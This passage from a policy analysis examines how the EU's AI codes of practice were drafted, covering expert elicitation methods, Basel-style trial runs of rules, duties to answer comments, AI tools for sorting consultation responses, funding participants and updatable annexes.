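Several platforms cut their commitments before the change took effect. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, found that the number of measures the large platforms subscribed to had fallen by about 31% since 2022, with particularly deep cuts in support for fact-checking. Twitter had already left altogether in 2023. Politics in the United States had also turned against fact-checking by early 2025, so the prospect of audits doesn't fully explain the cuts. Still, the obligations as a whole became looser despite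 the stricter wording, because companies could drop the measures they disliked one at a time.

Retreat on that scale would be harder under the AI Code. Even xAI's partial signature covers a whole chapter, so a signatory that objects to the rules on outside evaluators would have to give up the entire safety chapter to escape them. That would make a threat to leave more drastic and perhaps less believable, but the AI Office would also lose more if a company carried it out.

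### The code on labelling AI-generated content

The Commission kept independent chairs for its next AI code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, but changed some of the procedure. The code, drafted from November 2025 and completed in 2026, helps companies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act. Participants had about five weeks to comment on the first draft, compared with two for the general-purpose code, although the period again included Christmas. The Commission also published a list of participants, so outsiders know more about who took part. The chairs divided the work by type of duty, with one group covering the developers who mark AI output so that machines can detect it and the other covering the people and organisations that publish deepfakes and certain AI-written texts.

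More than 180 organisations have signed the Article 50 code. The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the full general-purpose code, plus xAI. Most of the difference is probably because Article 50 applies to far more organisations than the rules for general-purpose models do. A long list of signatories could also mean that the terms are easy to accept.

Some imprecise words remain after signature because they come from the Act itself. It requires developers to make their marking techniques effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. More bodies may interpret these words after signature, since national authorities enforce most of Article 50. A watermark that disappears when a picture is cropped might satisfy the authority in one member state but not in another.

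## Which changes to the process would produce more precise obligations?

Collecting experts' estimates in a structured way and testing draft clauses on real data before adopting them could supply numbers that the Code lacks. Other proposals, such as requiring drafters to answer comments, would mainly show why a clause ended up vague, though drafters who must give reasons may also write better clauses. All of these changes take time or money, and some interfere with each other.

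### Asking experts for numbers

The chairs asked open questions that let participants suggest severity tiers in their own words, and then had to combine the answers themselves. The Delphi method is more systematic. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), it uses repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction, much like the procedure behind the IPCC's later burning embers diagrams. Panels can be large, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts.

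The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with four steps:

1. *Investigate:* each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate, with reasons.
2. *Discuss:* the experts see all the estimates and talk about where they differ.
3. *Estimate:* each makes a second private estimate.
4. *Aggregate:* the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies within that range. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) report in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that this format reduces overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that the experts don't have to agree. Nobody can therefore block a result by holding out, as a member of a standards committee can.

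Researchers began applying IDEA to AI with a single question. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), they showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task a hypothetical model could solve on a benchmark called Cybench, and asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this to nine complete attack scenarios. They split the yearly damage from each type of attack into four factors:

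damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 12 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do €500,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is €30 million a year. If a new model raises the attempts to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage doubles to €60 million. Birch, the imaginary company that discounts test scores because real networks have defenders, could accept the estimate of 15 attempts but dispute the 8% success rate. The AI Office would then know which evidence to ask for, which it couldn't learn from a statement that the risk is "moderate".

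Convening such a panel takes considerable effort. Murray's team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For one ransomware scenario, each considered up to 50 combinations of risk factor and capability level, twice, with a workshop in between. The team describes this as weeks or months of work, and ran the human panel for that scenario only. For the other scenarios, it used a language model to simulate five fictional experts. The simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities, but they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI on quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also more certain. A regulator who replaced the panel with a model to save money might therefore set a laxer limit without noticing.

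The human experts' estimates of AI's effect varied more on harder benchmark tasks, which is a problem because a threshold for dangerous capability would be set among the harder tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. However, their method does show where experts disagree and by how much, and the Code's consultation left no public record of either.

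### Five experts and a limit of 6%

Even a well-run panel leaves the organisers with a choice. Suppose that five experts put the probability of some harm at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30%, and that a company must withhold its model if the combined estimate exceeds 6%. The table shows three common ways of combining the answers, and what happens if the most worried expert says 60% instead:

| Pooling rule | Highest estimate 30% | Highest estimate 60% |
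|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 15.6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.2% | 6.6% |

For the last rule, the organisers convert each probability into odds (30% becomes 30 to 70, or about 0.43). They then multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability.

With the original answers, the company must withhold the model under the mean but may release it under the other two rules. The mean is the right figure if one of the five is correct and nobody can tell which. The median limits the influence of a panellist who exaggerates, but also of one who has noticed something the others missed. Hemming and colleagues observe that analysts rarely have any validation for their choice of rule. Whoever runs the panel should at least fix the rule before seeing the estimates.

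### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "Classical Model" replaces some of this arbitrariness with a test. Experts first answer 10 to 15 calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about 90% of the time. Their scores determine how much weight their answers to the real questions get. If the expert who said 30% scored so badly that her answer got no weight, the mean of the other four would be 4.5%, and the company could release its model.

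Even experts with good reputations need testing. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that, across 33 applications of the method, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. They used most of the calibration questions to weight the experts and tested those weights on the rest. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted panels got a better combined score than equally weighted ones. They scored better because their ranges were narrower, although they were slightly less statistically accurate.

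They also compared single best estimates. When the experts' middle values were simply averaged, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 implies a reduction of about 39%. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights did nearly as well as performance weights, with simple averaging producing an error 1.46 times as large as this method. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which needs no calibration questions. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, whereas the middle of their combined ranges was close to the true figure of 200.

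Cooke is evaluating a method he invented. Hemming and colleagues tried it on questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found that it can improve on equal weights but is not guaranteed to. Organisers could test AI experts by asking them to predict next quarter's benchmark scores, but those who predict well may be no better than anyone else at judging an unprecedented catastrophe. For a code of practice, a panel of about ten people with equal weights and full ranges seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

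### Trying out a rule before adopting it

Bank regulators have long tested draft rules on the companies that will have to follow them. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Before it finished the Basel II rules in the 2000s, it ran several quantitative impact studies, in which banks applied the draft formulas to their actual loans and reported how much capital they would need. More than 350 banks in over 40 countries took part in the study that began in 2002.

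The trial results changed numbers in the rules. Basel II let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models. The trials suggested that this would reduce total capital in the system, so the Committee multiplied the credit-risk figures from those models by 1.06. In an American trial of 26 institutions, required capital fell by 15.5% overall and by 26% at the median institution. Banks also produced very different figures for similar loans. US supervisors postponed the rules and added limits on how far a bank's required capital could fall.

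The trials didn't fix the underlying weakness. In 2013 the Committee published a comparison in which 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. Differences between their models alone could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. In 2017 the Committee agreed that a bank's risk-weighted total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives, however safe the bank's own model makes its loans look.

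Measure 4.1 of the Code, under which companies set their own tiers, resembles Basel II without the standard formula. Nobody has measured how far the companies' judgements differ. The AI Office could do so fairly cheaply by sending every signatory the same ten files, each with an invented model's test results and safeguards, and asking whether the company's framework would permit release. If one company withheld seven of the ten models and another withheld two, the Office would have a measure of how loose the clause is, and neither company would have revealed anything about its products. A floor could be added later, such as a test result at which every company must treat the risk as unacceptable unless it adds further safeguards.

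Trial runs would also have helped with the KPIs. If a few companies had calculated their engineers' hours from the previous year's records, the chairs could have seen whether that target really was unsuitable for many companies, and whether the KPI on reporting uncertainty worked better. Companies have a reason to make a rule they dislike look expensive, so somebody has to check their figures. With 5 to 15 providers instead of 350 banks, even averages might reveal one company's results.

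### Answering comments

A duty to reply to comments would complement trials and panels, which address gaps in the evidence. It would help contributors like the Lisbon non-profit, which never learned why its thirty days were missing from the text. US law requires federal agencies to answer significant comments on a draft rule, as *DOCKET* (2026) explains, and courts can set the rule aside if an agency doesn't.

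A 1977 case shows how this affects a technical threshold. The Food and Drug Administration had set minimum temperatures, times and salt levels for smoked fish to prevent botulism. Commenters objected that the required heat would ruin some kinds of fish, and the agency didn't address the objection. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a company that smoked whitefish. The court held that an agency can't ignore an objection central to whether anyone can follow its rule, but it didn't say that the temperature was wrong.

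An agency can meet such a duty even during a mass campaign, because it can answer the same argument once, however many people send it. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments before it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Even with that volume, a court in 2019 returned part of the decision to the Commission for neglecting public safety, an issue that Santa Clara County in California, among others, had raised.

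The workload would have been manageable for the Code's chairs. If the 336 submissions on the second draft made 20 points each, and those 6,720 points reduced to 500 distinct issues, replying at half an hour per issue would take 250 hours, or about 19 for each of the thirteen chairs. Sorting the points into issues would take longer, but the contractors were already summarising the comments.

The larger drawback is defensive drafting. American agencies write long justifications because they expect lawsuits, and they sometimes issue guidance, which is exempt from the comment procedure, instead of rules. The AI Office might do the same and move even more of the substance into its workshops. The duty also needs someone to enforce it. A court is unlikely to strike down a voluntary code over a missing reply, but the Commission could refuse to assess a code as adequate until its drafters have published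 their replies.

### Software that reads the responses

The British government already uses language models to sort consultation responses. Its tool, Consult, proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the tool assigns each response to one or more themes. The savings are large. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the result. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government's own page on the tool, estimates that such work currently costs £20 million a year.

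In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult, evaluates the tool on a consultation about disability benefits. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. Consult scored 0.816 against a human reviewer, while two human reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The unit concludes that the tool agrees with people more than people agree with each other.

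This conclusion is less certain than the scores make it look. The reviewers saw Consult's answer first and corrected it if they thought it necessary, typically within 19 seconds, so they may have accepted some answers only because they were already there. The two scores also come from different phases, and officials gave more feedback on the themes between them. The difference between phases can be large. On replies from an organised campaign, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against people in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 that people scored against each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86, but nobody measured again how well two people agreed.

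The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool both ways. The tool scored 0.75 at assigning themes when people worked without seeing its output, and 0.93 when they started from its output. The questions also differed, so people's tendency to leave the tool's output unchanged may not explain the whole gap.

Technical rules depend more on rare comments than on average opinion. Suppose one engineer among 5,000 respondents points out that a required test damages the equipment it is supposed to protect. The evaluation of Consult wouldn't show whether the tool had lost her comment, because its comparison of theme rankings excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 in the second phase, as making a substantive point that was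 not on any list. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries by every model it tested represented minority opinions less well than others.

The choice of model also affects how comments are classified. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. All four were at least 91% accurate on whether a comment supported the rule. But when they could name the main argument freely, all four agreed on it for only 1.4% of comments. With a fixed list of themes written by experts, all four agreed on 30%. Najera and colleagues think the list hides disagreement more than it resolves it, since a comment can make several arguments at once.

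One suggestion is to have an official read the comments on which the models disagree. Even with the fixed list, the models split three or four ways on 156 comments, which an official could read in a day or two. Another partial remedy is the Department for Transport's separate search for "golden insights", which are rare points with high policy relevance. In live use, the tool found 90% of the insights on the final list, but the reviewers had started from the tool's list, so it is unclear how many both missed. Users can also have the tool flag responses that contain technical expertise or concrete proposals.

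The Code's drafters received a few hundred long submissions per round, few enough for people to read, whereas most responses in the benefits consultation were a few dozen words long. Software would have helped the chairs more as an index that linked every passage to the clause it criticised. Participants could then have found the replies to their criticisms, and chairs could have read the original passages instead of a contractor's summary.

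### Paying for expertise and publishing the minutes

In *DOCKET*'s sample of US rulemakings, industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety. No group raised the full range of concerns, which is a reason to care who comments. Language models can't fill the gaps, because 60% of the points in their comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in human comments, and the models hardly ever drew on experience.

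The concerns of groups that can't afford to take part may be missing from the record. California's utilities regulator pays consumer groups for work that contributes substantially to its decisions, and customers bear the cost through their bills. The EU funds some consumer and civil society representation in standardisation, but didn't for the Code. Ten specialists working half-time for ten months, at a full-time rate of €80,000 a year, would cost about €330,000. This would give the Lisbon non-profit someone who can read test logs, but not access to the logs, which companies hold. Paying groups afterwards, as California does, rewards useful work but excludes those that can't cover the cost in the meantime. Grants beforehand avoid this, but the body that chooses the recipients could favour less critical groups.

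Publishing minutes of company meetings would cost almost nothing and would let outsiders check who asked for what. Torchio and Goodger report that working group experts saw transparency decline around the time of the third draft, just as outsiders lost their last chance to comment in writing. They want official rules for drafting future codes, covering transparency and fairer representation.

Minutes may make meetings less frank. Economists found that after the US Federal Reserve decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, less experienced members came better prepared but debated less freely. A company might also refuse to describe a security flaw if competitors could read about it a month later. Minutes that name the company behind each request but leave out technical secrets would avoid most of these problems, because the public mainly needs to know what companies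 wanted changed.

### Numbers that can move

A drafter who knows that a figure will be hard to change has good reason to leave it out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, addresses this by making some changes quicker than others. To add a new chemical, countries need an amendment that each of them ratifies. To tighten the timetable for a chemical already covered, they can adopt an adjustment that binds everybody. The original text would have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Two rounds of adjustments, completed by 1992, required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996.

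A code could work in a similar way. The main text would require that outside evaluators have enough time, and an annex would set that time at thirty days for a cyber evaluation this year. Signatories to the present Code have to sign each new version, so they would need to agree in advance to accept updates within limits. For example, they might let updates change tests and testing times but not add new risks.

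The power to update a number doesn't ensure that it gets used. The Commission can already change the compute threshold without a new law, but it hasn't. An expiry date would force a decision, provided that a stricter rule applied after expiry. If the thirty-day rule lapsed with nothing to replace it, companies would gain from every delay.

### Where the remedies collide

Replying to comments conflicts most directly with the need for speed. Three rounds, each with the IPCC's usual eight weeks for comments and another four for replies, would take 36 weeks, not counting drafting, and the whole Code took less than ten months. An annex revised every few months can't go through that process. One option is to give the main text full rounds with replies, and to let annex entries take effect at once but expire after six months unless the drafters have answered the objections to them by then. Companies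 would have to follow a mistaken number for up to six months, which is tolerable for a testing period but less so for a limit that keeps a product off the market.

Anonymity can also conflict with openness. Delphi panellists speak more freely because their answers are anonymous, but minutes are published to show who said what. Drafters can accommodate both by publishing a panel's estimates and reasons without names, listing the members and their interests separately, and naming whoever requests a change to the text.

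Specialists are the scarcest resource. Murray's team needed 43 invitations to fill nine places, and the AI Office, the companies, the outside evaluators and any funded non-profit would all be recruiting from the same small group. Adopting every remedy at once would probably use up the available experts before the money. Sending ten files to each signatory takes the least of the specialists' time, and would show which clauses most need a number before anyone convenes a panel to supply one.
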